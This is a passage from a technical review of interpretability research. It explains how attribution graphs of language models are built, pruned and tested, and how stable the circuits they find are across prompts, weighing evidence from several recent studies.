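The graph's nodes are active features, the tokens of the prompt, error terms, and the most likely next tokens. The strength of an edge between two features is again the source's activation times a weight, but the weight now sums all the linear paths between them, whether directly along the residual stream or through the frozen attention heads. When the features are several layers apart, there are too many paths to list, so the researchers start from a target node and run one gradient calculation backwards through the model, treating the MLP outputs, attention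 patterns and normalisation factors as constants. This gives the strength of every edge into that target. They repeat the calculation for each target, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of active features.

The edges into a feature add up to its activation before the threshold. But error nodes have no incoming edges, so a trace that reaches one stops there. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user writes a request for malware in scrambled spelling, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal.

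### Ranking and pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, one needs to know how much each affects the answer through every route, including routes that run through other features. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total of all the edges into the same target. They put these shares in a matrix $A$. A path's strength is the product of the shares along it, so $A^2$ contains the total strength of all two-step paths, $A^3$ of all three-step paths, and so on. The indirect influence matrix is the sum:

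$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

The series comes to an end because the graph has no loops.

In an invented example for the acronym prompt, the "DAG" output receives 6 from a "say DAG" feature, 2 from a "Digital" feature and 2 from an error node. The "say DAG" feature receives 4 from "Digital", 4 from "Analytics" and −2 from a third feature. "Digital" has a direct share of 0.2 in the output and an indirect share of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 through "say DAG", so its influence is 0.44. The third feature has an influence of 0.12 even though it works against the answer, because influence is calculated from absolute values and so measures how much a node matters, not whether it helps or hinders.

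The researchers rank nodes by their influence on the likely outputs and keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total. They then prune the remaining edges in a similar way, at a threshold of about 98%. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. They chose the thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. For another acronym prompt, which the model completes with "SG", they report what different thresholds cost:

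| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from nodes still in the graph, counting both error terms and pruned nodes as unexplained. Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers the score only slightly. A 27-node graph is much easier to read than a 55-node one, but it leaves out a large part of the input to its nodes.

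### Grouping features by hand

A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes, many of them with almost the same role. In the acronym prompt, three features are active on "Digital", and they respond to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters for this prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues merge the three into one "supernode". After similar merging elsewhere, the graph has three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word's features promote features for saying its first letter in the right position, and these promote a "say DAG" feature and the output. Other features indicate that the text is inside an acronym that already has its N. "National" has hardly any influence in the graph, and the researchers suspect that it acts mainly by directing attention.

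This diagram depends on human judgement about which features belong together and what to call them. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from each graph.

Others have tried to automate this step. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) forms the groups with a fixed procedure and compares interventions on them with interventions on random sets of features. Each random set has the same number of features in each layer as the group it is compared with, and is drawn from outside all the labelled groups. Without this control, a group's effect might be due to its supposed meaning or simply to disturbing that many features. *ADAG* (2026) generates descriptions of groups from graphs of the MLP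 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B. Using the models' own neurons avoids the need for a transcoder, but each neuron may have several meanings.

### Intervening on the original model

So far, the graph describes only the local replacement model. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues change features in the original model while keeping attention frozen. They typically reverse the sign of every activation in a supernode and calculate the resulting MLP outputs over a range of layers. They then hold those outputs fixed and let the later layers run.

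On the acronym prompt, suppressing the features for a word also suppresses the features for its letter. The "say DA_" features weaken when the researchers suppress either "Digital" or "Analytics", as the graph predicts. Suppressing "say _A" in the same way has only a minor effect on the answer, and the researchers had to suppress it five times as strongly to see one. They attribute this partly to the supernode having only one feature, while "say D_" has six.

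Some of these tests are easier to pass than they look. With attention frozen, feature A acts on feature B along the same linear path that gave the edge its strength, so suppressing A is almost bound to suppress B, as Ameisen and colleagues point out. The prediction can fail at the next step, when the change in B should affect a feature C and then the output. The researchers also tried various ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect on the answer. They often had to push features to negative values, though setting them to zero should have been enough if the features captured the whole mechanism. These choices make it easier to get a result that agrees with the graph, so the tests support its main paths better than its exact numbers.

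If a graph passes these tests, we can claim that, on this prompt and with attention held fixed, these groups of features influenced the answer, and some of that influence went through the later groups shown. The tests don't show that the groups in the diagram are enough to produce "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues chose not to test their simplified diagrams for this, because the diagrams omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as the features in addition prompts that recognise a maths problem. The unpruned graph with its error terms does reproduce the output, but only because the error terms were chosen to make it do so.

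### Testing the graphs in bulk

Case studies can't show how often a typical edge would survive an intervention, so Ameisen and colleagues also ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. Each ablation covered the feature's own layer and the next two. They measured how much the activations of later features changed, and compared each change with the influence the graph assigned to that pair of features. The Spearman correlation averaged 0.72, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the pairs identically. Influence is therefore a fairly good guide to which pairs matter most, but the researchers used the absolute size of each effect, so the test doesn't establish whether the graph gets the direction of the effects right. In a similar test of effects on the output, influence was a better predictor than either direct edges or activations alone.

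A stricter check makes the same small internal change at one token in the original model and the local replacement model, then compares how it spreads. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The more detailed results give a range of 60% to 80% for the largest transcoder, depending on the layer and the kind of change. The discrepancies compound in later layers. The sizes of the effects diverge much more than their directions, possibly because the local replacement model uses frozen normalisation factors.

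So a claim that one feature affects another a layer or two later is better supported than a claim about a chain through most of the network. The successful case studies don't contradict this, since they mostly change whole groups of features and check whether the effects go in the expected direction. More worryingly, larger transcoders were slightly worse in some of these comparisons even though they reconstruct the MLP outputs better, so a more accurate reconstruction evidently doesn't always capture the mechanism more accurately.

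### How a transcoder can learn a different mechanism

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how this can happen in a very simple case. The network takes a list of numbers and computes the absolute value of each. A transcoder trained on random inputs finds the right features, one for positive and one for negative values of each number. Olah then changes the training data so that 5% of it is a single input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. A transcoder trained on this data learns an extra feature for that input. The network treats the input like any other, but the transcoder has memorised it because using one feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than using three.

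Olah's proposed remedy is to add a term to the training loss that penalises differences between the transcoder's slopes and those of the original layer. This removed the memorised feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. He describes the work as very preliminary, and he doubts that a perfect match is desirable in a real model, because superposition would add small slopes that nobody wants to reproduce.

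Cross-layer transcoders have a further problem because they can write to many layers. Ameisen and colleagues designed them this way to shorten the graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with ordinary per-layer transcoders has a path through seven successive Copenhagen features, which a cross-layer transcoder collapses into features in layer 1. The average path length falls from 3.7 steps to 2.3. This simplification is useful if the seven features only pass along the same signal. But in the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction, and the researchers accept that the graph would be unfaithful if the interaction also occurs in the original model.

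*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the usual training encourages such omissions. The penalty for a feature depends on the length of all its output vectors joined end to end into one vector. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{1+1+1+1} = 2$, whereas four separate features each writing one of those vectors would have a total length of 4. Once an early feature is active, having it also write the results of later steps therefore adds less to the penalty than activating new features for those steps.

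The researchers demonstrated this on a network whose mechanism they knew, because they had set its weights by hand. It has four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, which are each either on or off, and it computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d),$$

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is on. The first layer works out the two XORs and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it used no second-layer features at all. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table, with one for each of the four inputs that make the expression true, and they wrote the final answer directly. A per-layer transcoder recovered the second step.

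One reader objected that a single layer could have computed this function anyway, so it might not matter that the transcoder found a one-step solution. The researchers replied that the original network takes two steps, and the transcoder is meant to show how the original works. Another reader thought that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. The researchers disagreed, because two methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every pair of numbers and still be different methods. Even by that reader's standard, the graph makes at least one wrong prediction. It implies that cutting the connection between the two layers would not change the answer, but in the real network the answer depends on that connection.

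A lookup table is unusually easy with only 16 inputs, and the evidence from real models is weaker. In GPT-2 Small, the researchers' cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while a per-layer transcoder spread them evenly. They also traced how Gemma 2 2B continues a list of verbs in the MIT software licence with "sell". The per-layer graph includes features for present-tense verbs in lists. When the researchers suppressed these features, the answer changed to "selling", and on a licence they had invented it shifted towards forms such as "publishing" and "printing". The cross-layer graph has no such features and suggests plain memorisation. Nobody knows the true mechanism, so the per-layer graph could be the misleading one.

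The researchers suggest penalizing each layer's output vector separately. Someone who tried this informally on a Qwen 3 model reported little change in how active features were spread across layers. Until the problem is fixed, a missing step in a cross-layer graph is weak evidence that the model skips that step. An intermediate step that appears despite the penalty is stronger evidence that the model uses it.

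One can't choose between the two kinds of transcoder by comparing outputs either. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that both performed very similarly when they replaced the MLPs of an image classifier. Both stayed close to the original when they replaced only late layers, and both got worse when they replaced all layers for all parts of the image.

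### Replications on open models

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) introduced free software that builds these graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters. Other groups wrote their own versions. According to Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, these efforts reproduced many of the findings that *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) had reported for Claude 3.5 Haiku. For example, given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma 2 2B activates features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin". The graph also contains direct paths from Dallas to Austin. In many other graphs, so many error nodes appeared that they blocked the important paths.

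The replications also compared ways of making the graphs. On GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders generally had better replacement scores than per-layer ones of similar size, though not dramatically. This score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens instead of to error nodes. In one experiment, the researchers trained per-layer transcoders further to bring the replacement model's outputs closer to the original's. They succeeded, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705, so training for closer outputs doesn't guarantee that the replacement score will rise.

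The interpretability company Goodfire tested the method on a behaviour that other researchers had already explained. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* examines how GPT-2 Small completes dates, which Dunefsky and colleagues also studied, using the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier work had found neurons that promote years above the starting year and suppress those below it, whatever the starting year is. Goodfire's graph contained features that promote larger numbers, and finding them took far less manual work. But one of the strongest promotes years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 62 even when the starting year is 90. Another contributes only when the starting year is 11. A third, ranked 14th of 137 features by influence, promotes small numbers.

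These features may reflect a real difference between the neurons and the way the transcoder divides up their work, or they may result from how Goodfire chose them. Goodfire studied what each feature does using about 100 starting years, but selected the features from the graph for 1711 alone. Goodfire suggests that pooling scores over several prompts might remove some of the distracting features and bring the circuit closer to the known one.

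## How much circuits differ from prompt to prompt

Pooling scores over several prompts, as Goodfire suggested, removes distracting features only if the prompts share a mechanism. Since late 2025, several groups have studied whether prompts for the same task share a mechanism, and they disagree. Some conclude that a model uses different mechanisms for what people regard as one task, while others have found circuits with different edges that perform the same function.

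### An average that describes none of its prompts

Suppose a model answers four prompts by two routes that share no edges. On prompts 1 and 2 the answer depends on edges A1 and A2, and on prompts 3 and 4 it depends on B1 and B2. Each edge scores 1 on a prompt where the answer depends on it and 0 elsewhere.

| Edge | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
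| A2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

All four edges tie, so a researcher who keeps two of them may end up with A1 and B1, which don't form a complete route to the answer. Keeping all four gives a circuit twice the size of the one the model uses on any prompt and makes it look as if the two routes work together. Voting doesn't help either, because each edge appears in half of the single-prompt circuits. A 50% threshold therefore keeps all four edges, and a 75% threshold keeps none.

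The usual test, which ablates everything outside the circuit, would not detect this. The four-edge circuit passes on every prompt because it always contains the route needed for that prompt.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, produced the same effect in real models by mixing two tasks in one dataset. They scored a circuit $C$ by

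$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the gap between the logits for the right answer and a wrong one, $G$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every edge ablated. A score of 1 matches the full model, and 0 is no better than having no circuit. One of their mixtures combined sums such as "10 + 50 =" with entity-binding prompts, which list the contents of several boxes and then ask about one of them. The circuits contained the top 5% of edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

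| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is almost useless on the other task, but the mixed circuit does well on both because most of its edges come from those two circuits. Of its edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. A circuit can therefore have a high faithfulness score for a whole dataset even if the model uses two mechanisms, and researchers have to compare circuits from separate prompts to find out whether it does.

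### Measuring overlap

Most of these comparisons use the Jaccard index. For two circuits with edge sets $E_1$ and $E_2$, it is

$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|},$$

the number of shared edges divided by the number that appear in either circuit. In the four-prompt example, it is 1 between prompts 1 and 2, 0 between prompts 1 and 3, and 0.5 between any one prompt and the four-edge average.

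The index depends on the size of the circuits as well as their content. Two circuits that each contain a random 5% of a model's edges have an expected index of about 0.03. If each contains a random third of the edges, the expected index is 0.2. If one circuit lies entirely inside another that is twice as large, the index is only 0.5.

Some of the difference between two circuits also comes from the choice of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, an analysis first posted in October 2025, treat an edge's effect on one prompt as a random variable. Its value depends on which prompt and which corrupted version the researcher happens to draw. The task score is then an estimate of a mean:

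$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,x')}\big[S(e, x, x')\big],$$

where $S$ is the patching effect of edge $e$ on prompt $x$ with corrupted version $x'$. They tested GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: the Mary-and-John sentences, subject–verb agreement, and completing a date with a later year. For each, they drew 100 new datasets by sampling with replacement from the original one, repeated the discovery procedure on each, and compared the circuits by Jaccard index. They also varied the wording, the corruption and the settings of the method. Circuits proved highly unstable under nearly all of these changes.

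There are at least three reasons for this, and only some reflect errors. First, Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 Small on the Mary-and-John sentences, and the effects still varied widely between sentences. These effects have no estimation error for a given sentence and corruption, so the variation is real. It doesn't imply different mechanisms, because the same route may carry a stronger signal on some sentences. Second, attribution patching, which approximates the effects using gradients, produced even more variation relative to the average score. Third, the final selection can magnify tiny differences. If two edges average 0.101 and 0.099 and the cutoff is 0.1, a new sample of prompts may easily reverse which one is selected.

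A better approximation can remove part of the noise. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), a widely used method, moves the input in small steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. It averages the gradient over the steps and multiplies that by the total change in the edge's activation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* introduced a variant, CEAP, that multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step. Suppose the activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and then stays at 1, while the gradient is 4 in the first step and 0 in the second. EAP-IG gives the edge a score of 2, whereas CEAP gives it 4 because it counts the gradient only where the activation changed.

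The researchers compared the methods on four sets of 1,000 prompts, drawn from about 10,000 for each task, in two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models. CEAP's circuits overlapped between sets at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. But CEAP's circuits for different wordings still didn't agree.

### Circuits that follow the template

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence that a prompt's wording affects the circuit. Its method, ACC++, traces why attention heads attend where they do, which most attribution graphs leave out. It starts from the components that directly affect the answer and examines each head that attends strongly to some token. It splits the residual stream by the component that wrote each part, and again by the singular vectors of the head's query-key matrix, which are the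 pairs of directions the head matches. It then removes the most influential pieces one at a time until the head's attention to that token falls below a threshold. The removed pieces become the circuit's edges, and the procedure repeats for the heads that wrote them. Finding a circuit takes one run of the model and no corrupted prompt, but the method doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer's output.

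Franco and colleagues built 3,000 sentences of the Mary-and-John kind. They used 15 wordings, put the recipient either first or second in the opening pair of names, and wrote 100 sentences for each combination. They traced a circuit for every sentence a model completed correctly. They then computed the Jaccard distance, $1 - J$, between each pair of circuits and grouped the circuits by average-linkage clustering, which repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average distance.

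The circuits clustered differently in each of the three models. In GPT-2 Small, they split cleanly into two clusters by the order of the names, and wording made no clear difference within each cluster. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording, with little sign of a split by name order. In Gemma-2 2B, they separated somewhat by name order, but the boundary was blurred and several clusters mixed both name orders and different wordings.

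The clusters also depend on what counts as a part of the circuit. For GPT-2 Small, the researchers could compare circuits by 156 components, by 10,296 possible edges between them, or by 658,944 combinations of an edge and a direction. Finer units tended to separate the templates better. The same head and edge may carry different information on two prompts, and only comparing combinations of an edge and a direction shows that difference.

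In GPT-2 Small, one head in layer 9 that copies the recipient's name to the output seems to use different signals depending on the prompt. The researchers took the most typical circuit from each cluster and compared the head's inputs. On the side of the token that receives the information, the signals in the two circuits had negative cosine similarity, meaning they pointed in partly opposite directions. When the recipient comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the layer-9 head responds to that mark. When the recipient comes first, the mark doesn't help, and the head relies on more general cues about parallel structure. The labels for these signals come from a language model that was shown examples of text where each signal was strong. The researchers call such labels suggestive,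 but the difference in direction doesn't depend on them.

In Pythia-160M, prompts can fall into separate clusters even when their circuits differ only slightly. Franco and colleagues compared two wordings from different clusters, one about people "working at" a place and one about people "commuting to" it. The typical circuits for the two had almost all the same heads. The second wording contains "to" twice, and the main difference they identified was that one head in its circuit also marks the later "to" as the one that introduces the recipient. Most people would call this one mechanism with an additional step.

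They also tested 800 sentences in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese on mGPT, a multilingual model. Mostly the same components appeared in all four languages, but the signals grouped first by name order and then by language. More closely related languages tended to have more similar circuits (a correlation of 0.88), but this is weak evidence because there were only six pairs of languages.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports a sharper split on subject–verb agreement. The researchers found a separate CEAP circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in GPT-2 Small, at a size where the circuits were reasonably faithful on average. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits had substantial Jaccard overlap within each group but almost none between groups. Circuits also depended on the template in the Mary-and-John and later-year tasks, and in Pythia-160M. Because people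 can phrase a task in any number of ways, the researchers suggest that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task.

However, their agreement templates differ in what the model has to do as well as in phrasing. After "The authors said the teacher", the verb agrees with the word just before it. After "The teacher from the cities", the model must carry the number of "teacher" past another noun. The corrupted prompt changes only the noun the verb agrees with, so an edge gets credit only for carrying information about that noun. Circuits for the two templates could therefore differ a great deal even in a model with one general procedure for agreement, since only the second template requires moving that information between tokens. The low overlap shows that a circuit found on one template may poorly describe how the model handles another. It is weaker evidence for the researchers'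 further claim that the model has learned redundant algorithms.

### Different edges, the same computation

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) changed the tokens while keeping the task and its structure fixed. The model sees five words, a target word, ten distracting words, and then the first five words again, and should continue with the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training data, and built each sequence from words in a single band. They matched the bands for word length and used only lowercase words. For a fifth condition, they sampled words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency.

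They tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model and condition, they drew three separate datasets of 1,500 sequences and used 1,050 sequences from each to find a circuit, which gave 75 circuits in total. Their method, ACDC, goes through the edges in turn and removes any whose ablation changes the output by less than a threshold.

The circuits differed between frequency bands and were systematically larger for rarer words, but edges that appeared only in one band's circuit also improved performance on the other bands. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also indicated that the models could use them interchangeably. Bayat Makou and colleagues use the term "phantom specialization" for these structural differences,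 which on their own would suggest that the models have specialised circuits for rare words.

Redundancy can produce this result. Suppose either of two edges is enough to deliver a signal. ACDC removes whichever edge it tests first, because the other still delivers the signal, and then has to keep the other. The two possible test orders therefore give circuits with no edge in common, even though the model's computation is the same. A slight change in the data can also change which edge ACDC keeps, and the researchers found different circuits even when they repeated the procedure within one frequency band.

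The team also checked how strictly researchers test circuits. In a common version of the faithfulness test, which the team calls source-level, selecting one edge keeps all the outgoing edges of the component it comes from. This raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. Under the looser test, a circuit may work on new prompts because of edges that the discovery method rejected, so its success is weak evidence that the selected edges transfer.

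A negative result like this could mean that the tests are too weak to find a difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. One rule was to copy a token from earlier in the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, they used ablations to confirm, before any circuit discovery, that the rules relied on different components. Their procedure then detected differences in both structure and function.

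Their result has limits. The transfer test could reliably detect an advantage only if it was at least about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The circuits also ignore token positions and the features inside each component, so they could miss the kind of difference that Franco and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small, where the same head receives different signals. In a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement, the circuits also differed in structure but transferred broadly. The replication varied only how common the subject was, so it doesn't contradict the near-zero overlap between agreement templates.

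### Telling a new mechanism from an artefact

Whether circuits transfer seems to depend on the task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing syntax, complexity or subject matter but keeping the rule that links question and answer. They used 600 prompts to find each variant's circuit, then tested it on 200 prompts from another variant. They counted a transfer as a failure only if faithfulness fell by more than sampling noise could explain. They compared 136 pairs of variants across GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

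| Task | Pairs | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John sentences | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Sequence completion is similar to the copying task of Bayat Makou and colleagues, and here too every pair transferred in both directions. On the Mary-and-John sentences, which Franco and colleagues studied, only 3 of 21 pairs transferred both ways. Both sides of the dispute may be right about the tasks they chose, but it would be a mistake to apply either conclusion to language models in general.

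Overlap poorly predicted which pairs would transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that didn't transfer.

Better evidence that the mechanism changes would start with running circuit discovery repeatedly on one kind of prompt. Circuits for two different templates should differ more than two circuits for the same template, since otherwise the difference may be noise. Each circuit should also fail on the other template's prompts when only its selected edges are kept. If only one fails, the result is ambiguous, because one mechanism may include the other or the two may just share some parts.

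Even when a circuit found on one kind of prompt works on another, the model may use different mechanisms for the two. The mixed circuit for addition and entity binding, for example, works on both tasks because it contains both mechanisms. If every circuit in a study contained two routes in this way, all of them would transfer, even if the model used a different route on each kind of prompt. Experiments that swap activations can help distinguish shared steps from separate routes. If the model can use an intermediate result from one kind of prompt on another, the two computations probably share that step.

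Selective damage is more convincing evidence that two circuits differ than either overlap or transfer. Removing the edges unique to either circuit should hurt performance on its own kind of prompt but not on the other kind. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, found this pattern for two graphs of the same prompts. One was an attribution graph ending at the next token, and the other ended at the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept such as toxicity from the model's activations. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the features found only in the toxicity graph lowered the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing the features found only in the next-token graph changed the token every time but left the average score at 101.8. The separation was less clean for truthfulness, where removing the features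 found only in the probe's graph changed the next token on 25% of prompts.

These two graphs differ because they explain different outputs, so the result isn't evidence of two mechanisms for one task. It does show that differences between circuits can have clear, separate effects. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that the study by Franco and colleagues didn't include a transfer test. A circuit from one of GPT-2 Small's two clusters might therefore work on sentences from the other. The opposing signals in the layer-9 head make it plausible that the mechanisms do differ, and swapping those signals between the two kinds of sentence would test this directly.

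Faithfulness, a common measure of circuits, can make even a sound circuit look like a failure. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* describes an agreement prompt on which a 31-edge circuit missed perfect faithfulness by 0.27, while circuits with more edges missed it by as much as 80. The full model's behaviour barely changed between the clean and corrupted prompts, so the score divided an ordinary error by a number close to zero. A very poor score on one prompt may therefore reflect this division more than the quality of the circuit.

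### A shared core may not belong to the task

Palit and colleagues studied toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They report that graphs for the same concept differ at the edges but share a core of features, which the model starts using early and keeps using in later layers. They consider this consistent with several circuits leading to the same representation. Interpreting this core also requires knowing whether it would appear for an unrelated concept or task.

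*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (May 2026) examined both questions for six tasks in five models. The tasks ranged from addition and the Mary-and-John sentences to science exam questions. The researchers built each task circuit by the vote described earlier. Let $C_i$ be the circuit for prompt $i$, made of the top 10% of components or neurons, and let $S_P$ be the consensus circuit at threshold $P$. Their measure of consistency is the average share of a prompt's circuit that the consensus covers:

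$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

They did this with two attribution methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching. Relevance patching replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves the total attribution from one layer to the next. The results with $P$ at 50% depended heavily on the size of the units.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
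| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, relevance patching | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Effect of removing another task's circuit | About as harmful as removing the task's own | Far less harmful than removing the task's own |

The circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent from prompt to prompt but hardly specific to the task. With EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With relevance patching, the difference was 5.4 points. The neuron circuits were specific to the task but varied from prompt to prompt.

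The 88.6% figure doesn't rule out two evenly used routes, because it uses a 50% threshold. In the four-prompt example, the consensus circuit at 50% contains all four edges, so reuse is 100%. At 75%, reuse drops to zero. In the study, average reuse of components under EAP-IG was 60.8% at a threshold of 85% and 38.5% when a component had to appear in every prompt's circuit. So the prompts share a common core, but a large part of a typical circuit lies outside it.

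Much of that core probably does general work. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks are about 4% of the components but make up as much as 41% of a task circuit. In the two Gemma 2 models, they make up more than 90% of the EAP-IG circuits. An MLP block takes part in many computations, so we learn little about a particular task from finding one in its circuit. The same problem affects sparse models, which researchers train with most weights at zero in the hope of simpler circuits. The June variance study found that greater sparsity increased the overlap between circuits for different templates, but also between circuits for different tasks.

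Circuits differed more between methods than between tasks. The component circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the same task had a Jaccard index of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. A finding that two tasks share a circuit therefore needs confirmation from a second method.

The low reuse of neurons doesn't prove that the model does something new on every prompt. If a feature is spread across many neurons, different ones may pass the 10% cutoff on different prompts, and the researchers didn't test whether these sets of neurons were interchangeable. The few neurons that did recur were important. Removing them raised the study's measure of lost accuracy by about 51 points more than removing an equal number of random neurons did.

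### Clustering the prompts first

If prompts may use different mechanisms, researchers can sort them before averaging. Rai and colleagues propose representing each prompt by its list of edge scores, clustering the prompts by these lists, and then averaging within each cluster to find a separate circuit. In the four-prompt example, this would put prompts 1 and 2 in one cluster and prompts 3 and 4 in another, and each average would accurately describe its two prompts. The method doesn't require labels for the task or template each prompt comes from.

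Across four tasks and three models, the clusters gave circuits with distinct patterns of faithfulness. The researchers treat the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms, which is sensible because they are built from the same noisy single-prompt scores that averaging was meant to smooth. Prompts may also group together because they share a topic or a length. Each split still needs the same tests of transfer and selective damage as a split by template.

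Clustering also assumes that mechanisms come in separate kinds, but in Qwen2.5-7B the entity-binding circuits changed gradually with the position of the item the prompt was about. Circuits for neighbouring positions had a Jaccard index of 0.60 to 0.76, and the index fell steadily with distance, to 0.41 between the first and eighth positions. The circuit for the first position had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. These two circuits are not interchangeable, but there is no obvious position where one mechanism ends and another begins.

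## What goes wrong when one example stands for a general behaviour

A researcher who looked only at entity-binding prompts about the first item would have no reason to suspect that the circuit fails on the eighth. A trace of one prompt can show that the model used a certain route on that prompt, but not that it always uses that route, that it uses no other, or that the features along the route always have the same role. Ameisen and colleagues found counterexamples to all three claims.

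### Always, only, and the same role

Ameisen and colleagues came up with twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve, so tracing one of them would not reveal a single general feature for saying "during". Features from larger transcoders tended to be even less general. Part of this may be an artefact, because a large dictionary can split one general property into many narrow features. Even so, the features in one of these prompts' graphs are a poor guide to the features in another's.

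The 18-layer research model completes the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence, and it reaches that answer by two routes. On one, the words "plays" and "sport" activate features that promote sports in general. On the other, features for Michael Jordan activate basketball features, which promote "basketball" and work against "football". Suppressing the features at the start of either route had a large effect on the answer but a comparatively small effect on the other route. Someone who tested only the Jordan features would see a large effect and might well conclude that they explain the answer.

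Ameisen and colleagues grouped several features under the label "Michael Jordan", including one that activates more strongly on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan. They included it because features in a group need to share only one property that matters for the prompt. The label is reasonable for this graph, but it would be badly wrong for the same feature in an article about company mergers.

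### How far a sample of prompts can go

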